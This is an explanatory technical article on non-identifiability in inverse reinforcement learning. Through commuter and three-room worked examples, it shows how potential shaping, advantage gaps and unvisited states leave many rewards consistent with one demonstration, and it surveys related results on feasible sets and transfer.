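# Why demonstrated behaviour does not fix a unique reward: unspecified policy components and reward shaping in inverse reinforcement learning

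## Rewards, policies and what a demonstration records

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what an agent is trying to achieve from how it behaves. It expresses the goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action the agent can take in each situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a programmer writes down the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Engineers use the inverse version for tasks such as walking or driving, which people perform easily but struggle to write down as a formula. Economists and animal behaviour researchers use the same idea to find out what people and animals want.

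Infinitely many reward functions fit any given behaviour, so inferring a reward from behaviour has no unique answer. Some of these functions would lead a machine to act differently in situations the observed agent never met, while others differ in little more than notation. A small example introduces the terms needed to tell these two cases apart.

### A commuter's decision problem

A commuter going from home to the office can walk to the stop and wait for a bus, or cycle as far as a bridge and continue by the road or the towpath. The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process.

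A *state* is a situation in which she may have to choose: home, the stop, the bridge or the office. An *action* is something she can do there, such as waiting for the bus. The *transition rule* P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of ending up in state s′ after taking action a in state s. When she waits, the bus takes her to the office with probability 3/4; otherwise it is full and she stays at the stop. The *reward* r(s, a) is the number she receives for taking action a in state s. All rewards here are negative because each leg of the trip is a nuisance. The *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies the weight of a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.8, a nuisance one step away counts four fifths as much as the same nuisance now.

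A *policy* π is a rule giving an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. "Walk to the stop, wait for the bus, and if ever at the bridge take the road" is a policy. The *value* V(s) is the total discounted reward she can expect from state s onward if she acts as well as possible. Here it measures how bad she can expect the rest of the trip to be. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the same total if she takes action a first and acts as well as possible afterwards. For example, it could be the total expected reward for the whole trip if she sets off by bicycle.

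The *Bellman optimality equation* ties these quantities together:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), where the sum runs over next states s′ and V(s) is the largest Q(s, a) over all actions a.

She can judge a turning by the next leg plus the rest of the trip from where that leg ends. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in their survey, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that exactly one V satisfies the equation when there are finitely many states and γ is below 1. An optimal policy then takes an action with the highest Q in each state, and it never needs to randomise.

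| State | Action | Leads to | Reward | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Walk to the stop | Stop | −1 | −3 |
| Home | Cycle | Bridge | −2 | −4 |
| Stop | Wait | Office (3/4) or stop (1/4) | −2 | −2.5 |
| Stop | Go back | Home | −1 | −3.4 |
| Bridge | Road | Office | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Bridge | Towpath | Office | −3.5 | −3.5 |

Once she is at the office, all further rewards are zero, so the last column can be calculated from the others. At the stop, V = −2 + 0.8 × ¼ × V, which gives V = −2.5. From home, walking to the stop is worth −1 + 0.8 × (−2.5) = −3 and cycling is worth −2 + 0.8 × (−2.5) = −4, so she walks to the stop and takes the bus. An action's *advantage gap*, V(s) − Q(s, a), is the amount by which it falls short of the best action in the same state. Cycling from home has a gap of 1.

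### The inverse problem

In the inverse problem, the last two columns are missing. An observer knows the states, the actions, the transition rule and γ, and has watched the commuter take the bus. The observer must fill in the reward column so that her behaviour is consistent with pursuing that reward.

Researchers in control theory studied this question before it reached machine learning. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, worked back from optimal policies to the criteria behind them in some simple cases. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, took a linear system with quadratic costs and a single control variable. He looked for all the performance measures under which a given control law is optimal, and already expected more than one. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended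 Abstract)*, brought the problem to machine learning, and Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave it the form that most later work uses. They characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal, and offered three algorithms for choosing one. Two are for an observer who knows the whole policy, and the third is for an observer with only a finite number of recorded runs. They wrote that a key issue in every case was "degeneracy", meaning the size of that set.

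One reason to infer the reward instead of copying the policy is brevity. The reward for chess is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, whereas a policy for chess needs a move for every position. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell's description of the reward as the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

Sometimes the observer wants to know the reward itself. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a psychologist who watches a mouse to learn what motivates it. Reproducing the mouse's habits would not tell the psychologist what that motivation is.

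In practice, the most important reason to infer a reward rather than copy a policy is that the reward can be used to predict behaviour in a new environment. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied so little that past data contain hardly any evidence of what a lower one would do. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 study in which Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then computed how people with those preferences would behave under other tax rates. They calculated that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, increase revenue and reduce CO₂ emissions. Copying the owners' habits would not have made this calculation possible, because those habits were formed under the old tax. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement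 learning*, make the same point by citing the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change whenever the conditions they respond to change.

The method also works at scale. A team using Google Maps data fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent, according to Rawat and Rust, who believe it is the largest published real-world application.

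### What the observer has to go on

A demonstration lists states and actions in the order they occurred, without rewards: home, walk; stop, wait; stop, wait; office. The observer can estimate the policy from a long enough list by counting. Cao and colleagues divide the number of times the agent took action a in state s by the number of times it was in s. This fraction converges to the true probability for any state the agent keeps visiting. The agent never visited the bridge, so the fraction there is zero over zero, which is undefined.

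The agent whose behaviour the observer records is the *demonstrator*, also called the "expert" in the technical literature. The *support* is the set of states the demonstrator reaches with non-zero probability, and all other states are *unvisited*. The commuter's support is home, stop and office. It depends on what she likes, where she starts and how the world responds. For example, the support would include the bridge if she sometimes spent the night at a friend's flat beside it. A short recording can miss states in the support. Recording for longer fixes that, but it would not add the bridge, because the bridge is outside her support.

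Amin and Singh treat a recorded run as a partial policy, fixed on the states in the recording and unspecified elsewhere. A reward is consistent with the run if at least one completion of the partial policy is optimal under that reward. For the commuter, "take the road" and "take the towpath" are both allowed completions.

AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) stresses that even a complete policy would not be enough to infer a reward without some assumption about how behaviour and reward relate. If the sign of every reward in the table were reversed, a commuter who always picked the worst available action would make exactly the same trips as the original commuter. Only an assumption can rule her out, because nothing in the recording distinguishes the two.

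Most work in the field assumes that the demonstrator is either optimal or soft-optimal. An *optimal demonstrator* always takes an action with the highest Q. A *soft-optimal demonstrator* maximises reward plus an entropy bonus, which is larger when her choices are more spread out, so she takes every action with some probability and better actions more often. A coefficient λ sets the size of the bonus, and as λ shrinks to zero, the soft-optimal demonstrator becomes optimal. The *feasible set* is the set of rewards consistent with the demonstrated policy under the observer's assumption about the demonstrator.

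The soft version is useful because people make mistakes. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that real demonstrations may not be perfectly optimal for any non-trivial reward, and that the entropy bonus lets an algorithm treat the mistakes as random. Suppose the commuter cycles one morning in twenty. An observer who assumes she is optimal has to conclude that bus and bicycle are equally good. An observer who assumes she is soft-optimal concludes that the bus is better by λ × log 19, or about 2.9λ. The same recording therefore supports quite different rewards, depending on what the observer assumed before seeing it.

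### Rewards that fit any behaviour

If every entry in the reward column is zero, every Q-value is zero and all actions tie. Every policy is then optimal, including taking the bus, cycling, or walking back and forth between home and the stop forever. The zero reward therefore belongs to the feasible set of every optimal demonstrator. Any other constant reward has the same effect, provided the agent also receives it at the office.

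Observing the agent in more environments does not rule out the zero reward, because that reward is consistent with any behaviour. Amin and Singh point out that an indifferent agent may happen to behave exactly like one with real preferences, so an algorithm that always recognised indifference would be wrong about the agent with preferences. Their definition of successful identification therefore exempts constant rewards and accepts any answer when the agent is indifferent.

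The ambiguity extends beyond constants. Cao and colleagues mention another reward that fits, which gives the agent a positive amount for the observed action in each state and nothing for any other action. (The amount should be the same in every state, which they do not require, because otherwise a detour to a state with a larger reward can beat the observed route.) Such a reward makes the observed policy the only optimal one. For the commuter, it means that she takes the bus because she likes doing what she does.

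Rescaling is more benign, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every Q by that number and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. Amin and Singh compare it to counting in cents instead of dollars. They work with rewards that depend only on the state, where adding the same constant to every state's reward also leaves the ranking unchanged. They remove both freedoms with a *normalisation*, a convention that picks one reward from a set of equivalent ones. Theirs sets the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1, so (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1).

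The scale of the reward affects a soft-optimal demonstrator's behaviour as long as λ stays fixed. At the bridge, the road is worth 1 more than the towpath, so with λ = 1 a soft-optimal commuter would take the road 73 per cent of the time. Doubling the rewards raises this to 88 per cent. Gleave and Toyer therefore list positive rescaling among the changes that preserve an optimal demonstrator's policy, but not among those that preserve a soft-optimal demonstrator's policy.

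### Two kinds of freedom

Excluding constant rewards still leaves a great many that fit the demonstrated behaviour. Gleave and Toyer sort these by whether the differences between them change the optimal policy. Some differences, such as scale or potential shaping, never do, and in their view can be ignored. Many others do change it, "yet perhaps only in states that were never observed".

Both sorts are easy to produce in the commuter's table. If we swap the two rewards at the bridge, the towpath has reward −2.5 and the road −3.5. The best route from the bridge is still worth −2.5, nothing changes at home or at the stop, and the commuter's recorded trips fit as well as before. But an agent that optimises the swapped reward will take the towpath whenever it is on the bridge. An agent's *default behaviour* is what it does outside the support when it optimises the learned reward. The *unspecified-policy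 freedom* is the part of the non-uniqueness that determines this behaviour.

With the other rewards held fixed, the commuter's behaviour does limit how pleasant the bridge can be. If the best route from the bridge were worth more than −1.25, cycling would beat the bus from home, and her choice of the bus would be a mistake. But her behaviour doesn't show which way she would go from the bridge.

The other sort comes from giving the commuter a bonus when she arrives at the stop and taking it back, adjusted for discounting, when she leaves. With a bonus of 5, the reward for walking to the stop rises from −1 to 3, and both rewards at the stop fall to −6. The trip from home is still worth −3 by bus and −4 by bicycle, and the gap between waiting and going back is still 0.9. This is *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for some function Φ of the state. The range of rewards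 it allows is the *shaping freedom*. It doesn't affect any choice in this environment, but it matters to someone who reads the reward as an explanation, since the commuter now seems to enjoy walking to the stop and strongly dislike standing there.

Suppose the company now withdraws the bus. A copy of the old policy takes the commuter to the stop and leaves her there forever, for a discounted return of −9 from home. An agent that plans with the original reward cycles and takes the road, for a return of −4. An agent that plans with the swapped reward also cycles but takes the towpath, for a return of −4.8 under the commuter's own reward. Her recorded trips fit both rewards perfectly, and recording more of her bus journeys would not have distinguished them. Asking whether she prefers the road or the towpath would have. Gleave and Toyer mention such comparisons as an alternative to demonstrations,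 though they require more mental effort from the person answering.

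## A three-room example: all the rewards that explain one route

Changing a few entries in the commuter's table produced new rewards that fit her trips, but only one at a time. In a smaller world, we can write down every reward that fits.

The world is a building with three rooms. The demonstrator starts in the Hall, where it can go east to the East room or west to the West room. In either of those rooms it can stay or go back to the Hall. Moves always succeed, the walk never ends, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The demonstrator is optimal. It goes east and then stays in the East room, so it visits only the Hall and the East room, which make up its support.

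### Working backwards from values to rewards

Normally the rewards come first and the Bellman equation gives the values. An observer can also use the equation in the other direction. When moves are certain, it becomes Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γV(s′). Writing g(s, a) for the advantage gap V(s) − Q(s, a) and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = V(s) − γV(s′) − g(s, a).

Every reward has this form, since every reward has a V and a set of gaps. Conversely, we can choose any three numbers for V and any gaps that are zero or positive, with at least one zero in each room, and calculate r from the formula. For this r, the sum r(s, a) + γV(s′) equals V(s) − g(s, a). Its largest value in each room is V(s), because no gap there is negative and at least one is zero. The chosen numbers therefore satisfy the Bellman equation, and since only one V can satisfy it, they are the true values for r.

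The demonstration adds two facts. Going east from the Hall and staying in the East room are both best actions, so their gaps are zero. The six rewards are then:

| Room | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hall | East | V(Hall) − 0.9 V(East) |
| Hall | West | V(Hall) − 0.9 V(West) − g(Hall, west) |
| East | Stay | 0.1 V(East) |
| East | Back | V(East) − 0.9 V(Hall) − g(East, back) |
| West | Stay | 0.1 V(West) − g(West, stay) |
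| West | Back | V(West) − 0.9 V(Hall) − g(West, back) |

The right-hand column contains three values and four gaps, but these seven numbers reduce to six, the same as the number of rewards. One of the two West-room gaps must be zero, so both can be replaced by a single signed number d, the Q of staying in the West room minus the Q of going back. An agent in the West room stays if d is positive and leaves if d is negative.

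That makes six numbers. The three values correspond to the freedom to shape the reward, because V(s) − γV(s′) is potential shaping with Φ = −V. The two gaps in the visited rooms measure how much worse the demonstrator's rejected actions are than the chosen ones. The last number, d, determines the default behaviour.

Each table of six rewards corresponds to exactly one combination of V and a signed Q-difference for each room. Before the demonstration, each of the three differences could have either sign. The demonstration fixes only the signs in the Hall and the East room, so the feasible set is still six-dimensional. Of the eight policies that pick one action per room, two remain, and they differ in the West room.

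The changes of unit and baseline from the commuter's example also apply here. Doubling every reward doubles all six numbers. Adding 1 to every reward raises V by 10 in every room but does not change the gaps or d.

### Three rewards that fit

The demonstrator could be like the commuter who takes the bus because she likes doing what she does. A footnote in *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) gives a reward of this kind, which assigns 0 to the demonstrator's actions and −1 to all others. The demonstrator has no recorded action in the West room, so the observer has to supply one.

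We build reward A with the recipe, as if the demonstrator would leave the West room. Reward B is A with the two West-room entries swapped. Reward C is A plus potential shaping with Φ(West) = 10 and Φ = 0 elsewhere. Shaping adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the reward for entering the West room and subtracts 10 from the reward for leaving it. Staying counts as both leaving and entering, so its reward changes by 9 − 10 = −1.

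| Room | Action | A | B | C | Q under A | Q under B | Q under C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | East | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hall | West | −1 | −1 | 8 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| East | Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| East | Back | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| West | Stay | −1 | 0 | −2 | −1 | 0 | −11 |
| West | Back | 0 | −1 | −10 | 0 | −1 | −10 |

For A and B, each room has an action with reward 0 and no reward is positive, so V is 0 in every room and each Q equals the reward beside it. East is therefore best in the Hall, and staying is best in the East room.

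Under reward C, V is still 0 in the Hall and the East room. Going back from the West room gives −10 + 0.9 × 0 = −10, and staying one more step gives −2 + 0.9 × (−10) = −11, so V(West) = −10. Going west from the Hall is then worth 8 + 0.9 × (−10) = −1, which is worse than the 0 for going east.

Someone who read C without doing this sum would probably predict the demonstrator's actions wrongly. The largest entry in the table, 8, belongs to an action the demonstrator never takes. In the West room, the reward is −2 for staying and −10 for leaving, yet an agent that optimises C leaves, because it would receive −2 on every step it stayed, for a discounted total of −20 if it never left.

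An agent that starts in the West room goes back to the Hall under A and C, and stays where it is under B. All three rewards fit the recording perfectly. Their values, gaps and d make the relation between them easier to see:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| V(Hall) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| V(East) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| V(West) | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Gap of going west from the Hall | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gap of leaving the East room | 1 | 1 | 1 |
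| d | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Reward B differs from A in two entries of the reward table and C differs from A in three, but each differs from A in only one of the six underlying numbers. The number of entries on which two rewards disagree is a poor guide to whether they lead to different behaviour.

Giving both West-room actions the same reward does not avoid the choice between A and B. The actions lead to different rooms, so the agent is still not indifferent between them. The footnote's recipe, taken literally, gives both actions −1, since neither is one of the demonstrator's. Staying for good is then worth −10, while going back gives −1 once and the walk to the East room adds no further penalty, so the agent goes back.

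### The feasible set in the literature

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* described the feasible set through linear inequalities. Amin and Singh restate them for rewards that depend only on the state. A policy π is optimal for a reward R exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0.

The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the value of following π from each state. Multiplying it by P_π gives the value of wherever the demonstrated action leads, and multiplying it by P_a gives the value of wherever the alternative action a leads. The inequality therefore means that the demonstrated action leads somewhere at least as valuable as wherever any other action leads.

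The same reasoning works when rewards depend on the action too. For the six rewards in the building it comes down to three conditions:

- r(East, back) + 0.9 r(Hall, east) ≤ 1.9 r(East, stay)
- r(Hall, west) + 9 r(West, stay) ≤ r(Hall, east) + 9 r(East, stay)
- r(Hall, west) + 0.9 r(West, back) ≤ 0.19 r(Hall, east) + 1.71 r(East, stay)

Each condition compares the demonstrator's route with a detour, which must not be better than the route. The detours are leaving the East room and returning, going west for good, and going west and coming straight back. Two of the three conditions concern the West room because the observer doesn't know which action the demonstrator would prefer there and must check that neither makes the trip worthwhile. For C, the left-hand sides are −1, −10 and −1, and the right-hand sides are all 0.

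Inequalities are a convenient way to test a given reward. To generate rewards, it is easier to have a formula. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, derived one for the discounted case, and it is the formula used above. They call it the explicit form of the feasible set. A reward is feasible if and only if it is the sum of two terms. One is zero for the actions the demonstrator plays and zero or negative for those it does not. The other is V(s) minus the discounted expected value of the next state. If every action the demonstrator leaves out has a strictly positive gap, the demonstrated policy is the only optimal one. (Their definition requires the policy to be optimal in every state, visited or not, whereas the building needs the looser version that leaves the West room open.)

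Metelli and colleagues point out that the gap term depends on the demonstrator's policy but not on the environment, while the value term depends on the environment but not on the policy. We can therefore trace an observer's mistakes to one term or the other. Suppose the west door sticks one time in ten, leaving the agent in the Hall, and the observer believes it always opens. With the values and gaps of reward C, the correct entry for going west is now 7.1, but the observer still calculates 8. For reward A the mistake has no effect, because V is zero in every room.

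The formula carries over to tasks with a fixed number of steps. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) gives each step its own V and its own gaps, with no discounting and with V set to zero after the last step. The paper also observes that, for an optimal demonstrator, it matters whether an action is ever taken but not how often. One deliberate trip west in a thousand would force the gap of going west to be exactly zero.

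The building has only three rooms, so the whole set can be written out by hand. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) proved in *Reward Compatibility* that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can learn the feasible set efficiently when the number of states is very large or infinite, even under a popular simplification in which rewards and transitions are linear combinations of known features. They propose measuring how far the demonstrator's return falls short of the best possible return under a given reward, instead of asking whether that reward belongs to the set.

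### One number per room

Much of the freedom in choosing a reward for the building comes from letting it depend on the action. Suppose instead that the reward for each step depends only on the room the agent is in. The reward then consists of three numbers rather than six, and the inequalities reduce to requiring that the East room's reward be at least as large as the Hall's and the West room's.

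If the East room's reward is strictly higher than the Hall's, we can choose the baseline and unit so that the Hall's reward is 0 and the East room's is 1. Only the West room's reward, w, is then unknown, and it can be any number up to 1.

This does not settle what an agent does if it starts in the West room. It can stay, which is worth 10w, or collect w once and walk to the East room, which is worth w + 8.1 in total. It leaves if w is below 0.9 and stays if w is above 0.9. So if the West room's reward is above 0.9 but still below the East room's, an agent that starts in the West room stays there, even though an agent that starts elsewhere would not go there. The demonstrator's route is compatible with both staying and leaving.

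### Why the size of a gap matters

The sizes of the two gaps in visited rooms are a third freedom, separate from the two in the commuter's example. Making it ten times worse to go west doesn't change the best action in any room, so it doesn't affect default behaviour. It isn't shaping either, because shaping never changes a gap. In the original building, an agent that optimises the reward behaves identically whatever the sizes are.

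Metelli and colleagues explain in the 2021 paper that an observer who sees an optimal demonstrator take an action learns that the action is best, but not how much worse the others are. The sizes of these differences begin to matter when the best action is no longer available.

Suppose a new fire regulation forbids anyone to linger in the East room, which makes the demonstrator's old route illegal. Take reward A, but let the gap for leaving the East room be x and the gap for going west be y, both unknown. The agent can now walk back and forth between the Hall and either the East room or the West room. Each round trip to the East room loses 0.9x, because the loss comes one step later and is discounted, and each round trip to the West room loses y. The agent should therefore use the East room if 0.9x is less than y.

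With both gaps at 1, as in A, the agent keeps going east, for a total of about −4.7 against −5.3 for the alternative. If x is 5, it goes west. Both cases fit the recorded route and give the same default behaviour in the old building, where an agent in the West room goes back to the Hall. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) treats restrictions of this kind in general, by giving some actions a cost and the agent a budget. The fire regulation corresponds to a cost of 1 for staying in the East room and a budget of zero.

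A change in the building can have a similar effect without forbidding anything. It makes no difference to A, because the best reward for any action in any room is 0, wherever the doors lead. It can matter in the version with one number per room. There, w = 0.5 and w = 0.8 lead to the same policy in all three rooms, which is to go east, stay there, and leave the West room if you are in it. But going west is worse by 1.26 if w is 0.5 and by 0.99 if w is 0.8.

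If the east door now jams and opens on only one try in four, trying it until it opens is worth about 6.9 from the Hall. Going west and staying there is worth 9w, which is 4.5 if w = 0.5 and 7.2 if w = 0.8. An agent that has learned w = 0.5 keeps trying the east door, while one that has learned w = 0.8 goes to the West room and stays there.

Metelli and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption in their analysis of transfer. They require every reward that fits the demonstrator's behaviour in the first environment to also fit what the demonstrator would do in the second, and they consider this requirement unavoidable when the observer has seen only the first. The jammed door violates the assumption even in a building with three rooms and one unknown number, so the assumption is a strong one to make about a real task.

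An observer could also require a minimum gap, for example that every action the demonstrator avoids is worse by at least some amount β. This rules out the zero reward but still allows any gap of β or more. Metelli and colleagues showed in 2023 that slight errors in the estimated transition probabilities change the full feasible set only slightly, but can shift the set with a minimum gap by a fixed distance, however small the errors are. The same can happen if the observer allows only rewards that depend on the state alone.

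### Measuring the gaps

Some kinds of additional evidence narrow the sizes down. One is the behaviour of a soft-optimal demonstrator, such as the commuter who cycled one morning in twenty. Another is the same demonstrator's behaviour in a different environment, which Amin and Singh use.

In one example, an agent in a grid maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. x may be the only square it finds rewarding, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y and pass through y whenever that adds no steps. Its behaviour in this maze fits both explanations. In a second maze with different walls, its behaviour shows that y is rewarding. In a third, it chooses y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which gives the observer some idea of how the two rewards compare.

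They also measured the error in estimating rewards from a single maze. In simulations on a 10 × 10 grid, one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The observer saw the agent's complete policy, with an action for every square. Even with the best of many combinations of maze and algorithm settings, the estimated reward for at least one square was typically off by more than 5.

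Amin and Singh show that a few well-chosen experiments are enough if the experimenter can rebuild the environment at will. The method works for any number of states, but it is easiest to follow with the single unknown w. The experimenter puts the agent in the West room and lets it choose between staying and pulling a lever. The lever sends it to the East room with probability p and to the Hall otherwise, and this time it can never leave the room where it lands. Since the East room gives a reward of 1 per step and the Hall gives 0, pulling the lever yields p per step on average, while staying yields w. If the agent pulls the lever, w is at most p, and if it stays, w is at least p.

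Suppose the experimenter already knows that w lies between 0 and 1. If the experimenter starts with p at one half and halves the remaining range after each choice, ten choices determine w to within a thousandth. With more rooms, the experimenter can test them all in parallel, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of rooms and of the precision required.

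## States the demonstrator never visits

The demonstrator's route through the building does not determine d, the choice in the West room. Some rewards fit the route but imply the wrong choice in a room the demonstrator never visits. The usual definition of the feasible set excluded these rewards until 2024, when Lazzati and colleagues, in their paper on learning from a fixed dataset, proposed a definition that includes them.

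### Two definitions of the feasible set

The older definition, which Metelli and colleagues introduced in 2021, assumes that the demonstrator has a policy π for every state, including those it never reaches. A reward belongs to the older set if π is optimal everywhere, which means that for every state s and action a,

Q^π(s, π(s)) ≥ Q^π(s, a).

Here Q^π(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards.

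The newer definition requires only that J(π) = J\*, where J(π) is the expected return of π from the start and J\* is the highest expected return possible from there. Every reward that satisfies the older definition also satisfies the newer one, and the two definitions are equivalent if the demonstrator visits every state.

Suppose the demonstrator would have left the West room if it had been there. Reward A, under which leaving is best, then belongs to both sets, while Reward B, under which staying is best, belongs only to the newer set. The newer set allows any value of d, and the older set allows only values of zero or less. If the demonstrator would have stayed instead, B would belong to both sets and A only to the newer one. To determine the older set, an observer therefore needs to know what the demonstrator would have done in a room it never visited.

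Theorem 3.1 in the 2024 paper restates the newer definition in terms of single actions. A reward belongs to the newer set exactly when the inequality above holds in every state of the support, for every policy that agrees with the demonstrator's inside the support, whatever it does elsewhere. For the building, this produces the three inequalities given earlier. There is no inequality for the West room itself, so the reward can favour either action there.

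Both conditions pick out the same rewards, although Amin and Singh's sounds weaker because it requires only that at least one completion of the partial policy be optimal. If the demonstrator's route is at least as good as a detour on which the agent behaves as well as possible, it is also at least as good as the same detour with worse behaviour. The newer set is therefore the union of the older sets, one for each way of filling in the missing choices. There are two ways to do this in the building, and there would be 1,024 in a building with ten unvisited rooms and two actions in each.

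The 2024 paper deals with tasks that last a fixed number of steps, where the best action can depend on how many steps remain. The support therefore consists of the pairs of a state and a step that the demonstrator visits. A five-step walk through the building has 15 possible pairs, and the demonstrator visits five of them: the Hall at step 1 and the East room at steps 2 to 5. The Hall at step 3 is outside the support, even though the demonstrator visits the Hall at step 1.

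A missing entry in the observer's copy of the policy does less damage than a wrong one. If the copy has no entry for a room, the set of compatible rewards still contains the demonstrator's true reward, along with others that the entry would have ruled out. A wrong entry, for instance from a misread recording, reverses the corresponding inequality and can exclude the true reward.

### Whether the difference matters

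Lazzati and colleagues argue that requiring the right choice in unreached states is "unnecessary (and even impossible)" if the aim is to train an agent that earns as much reward as possible from the start. An agent that optimises B goes east and stays there, so it never enters the West room, where it would behave differently from the demonstrator.

For B this is correct, as long as the agent starts in the Hall, the doors lead where they did before, and the agent makes no mistakes. For some other rewards in the newer set, the agent also has to break ties in the demonstrator's favour. For example, the set includes the zero reward, and an agent optimising it may well walk west on its first move and stay there. This problem doesn't arise under A or B because going west is strictly worse under both.

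To see what happens when the other conditions fail, suppose the demonstrator's true reward is A. The table gives the discounted return, measured by A, of an agent trained on each reward.

| Situation | Trained on A | Trained on B |
|---|---|---|
| Original building, starting in the Hall | 0 | 0 |
| Agent starts in the West room, or someone pushes it in | 0 | −10 |
| Agent takes the wrong action one time in a hundred | −0.10 | −0.19 |
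| East door locked, so the Hall's only exit is west | −5.3 | −10 |

In the second row, we count the return from the moment the agent is in the West room. The difference in the third row is small because the agent rarely goes west by mistake and because discounting shrinks later rewards. But once the agent trained on B is in the West room, it leaves only by making another mistake, which takes a hundred steps on average.

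The argument for ignoring unvisited states is therefore sound for a very reliable agent that works in the demonstrator's own surroundings. It is much weaker for a robot that people bump into, or for anyone who wants to use the reward in a new environment. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a new environment changes which states an agent visits, so transfer places strict requirements on what the demonstrations cover. Its example is a train line closure, after which commuters choose new routes according to how much they care about speed, cost and crowding.

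*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) measures how far an agent might stray from the demonstrator's path. For each state and step, it divides the probability that the agent is there by the probability that the demonstrator is there. C is the largest value of this ratio under any policy the learning algorithm might produce. If C is finite and the demonstrator is optimal, an algorithm called SPOIL can learn a nearly optimal policy from a finite number of recordings. The number of recordings that guarantees this grows with the fourth power of C. If the algorithm might produce an agent that enters the West room, C is infinite, because the demonstrator's probability of being there is zero.

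A state that the demonstrator reaches in one run out of a hundred is a smaller problem, because the chance that every run misses it falls below 5 per cent after about 300 runs. When an observer has only a few runs, *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2025) recommends learning with a smaller discount factor than the demonstrator's. A smaller discount factor makes the agent more short-sighted, which reduces the number of policies that could be optimal, so a few examples are less likely to suggest the wrong one.

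Their bound on the loss is the sum of two terms. The first comes from errors in the estimated reward, and it grows with the discount factor γ used in learning and shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. The second comes from planning with the wrong discount factor, and is proportional to (γ₀ − γ) / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)), where γ₀ is the demonstrator's own. As the number of examples grows, the first term goes to zero, leaving the bound lowest at γ = γ₀. A shorter horizon therefore helps when there are too few examples, but it cannot supply the missing choice in the West room.

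### Where untried actions lead

So far we have assumed that the observer knows where every door leads. An observer who has only the recordings knows only where the demonstrator's own actions lead. This second gap in the data affects visited rooms too. For example, the demonstrator stood in the Hall but never opened the west door, so the observer doesn't know where that door leads.

Reward C shows why this matters. It gives 8 for going west from the Hall, which is harmless because the West room has a value of −10 under C. If the west door led to the East room instead, going west would be worth 8 and going east 0, so the demonstrator's route would no longer be optimal. The recordings would be the same in both buildings. An algorithm that sees only the recordings must give the same answer for both, although C belongs to the feasible set of one and not of the other. Lazzati and colleagues use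 a pair of environments like this to prove that, in general, no amount of data is enough to learn the feasible set under either definition. (Under the newer definition there is an exception for states that no policy can reach, since they have no effect on any return from the start.)

They propose learning two sets that bracket it. The smaller set contains the rewards that fit under every transition rule consistent with the data, and the larger set contains those that fit under at least one. They prove these are the tightest brackets anyone can learn from the data.

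Rewards A and B belong to the smaller set. Neither contains a positive number, and the demonstrator's route earns 0, so no detour can earn more, wherever the doors lead. C is only in the larger set. It has the same optimal policies as A in the real building, but an observer needs to know where the west door leads to verify this. A reward of −1 for staying in the East room and 0 for everything else is outside both sets, because an agent could avoid the penalty in any building by choosing other actions.

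The 2024 paper allows a second set of recordings, from someone other than the demonstrator who explores more and need not behave well. Recordings of a person wandering through the building would show where the doors lead, but not what the demonstrator would do in the West room. The paper's main algorithm, PIRLO, estimates transition probabilities from such recordings. It allows for error in the estimates, so with high probability the true feasible set contains PIRLO's smaller set and lies inside its larger one. An engineer can use PIRLO to classify a reward as feasible, infeasible or undecided. Lazzati and colleagues tried this with highway driving data and a few human-readable rewards.

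The result is much worse if the only data come from a deterministic demonstrator, which is the most common case in practice. Every reward in the smaller set must then, provably, give the demonstrator's action at least as high an *immediate* reward as any other action in the same visited state. This is because an untried action might lead to the same place as the demonstrator's, in which case the one with the higher immediate reward would be better.

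This excludes any reward under which the demonstrator gives something up now for a later benefit, including the commuter's true reward. At the stop, her reward is −2 for waiting and −1 for going back. An observer who has never seen anyone go back cannot rule out that going back leads straight to the office, in which case waiting would be a mistake. In the paper's words, the restriction makes inverse reinforcement learning "closer to behavioral cloning", the direct copying of actions.

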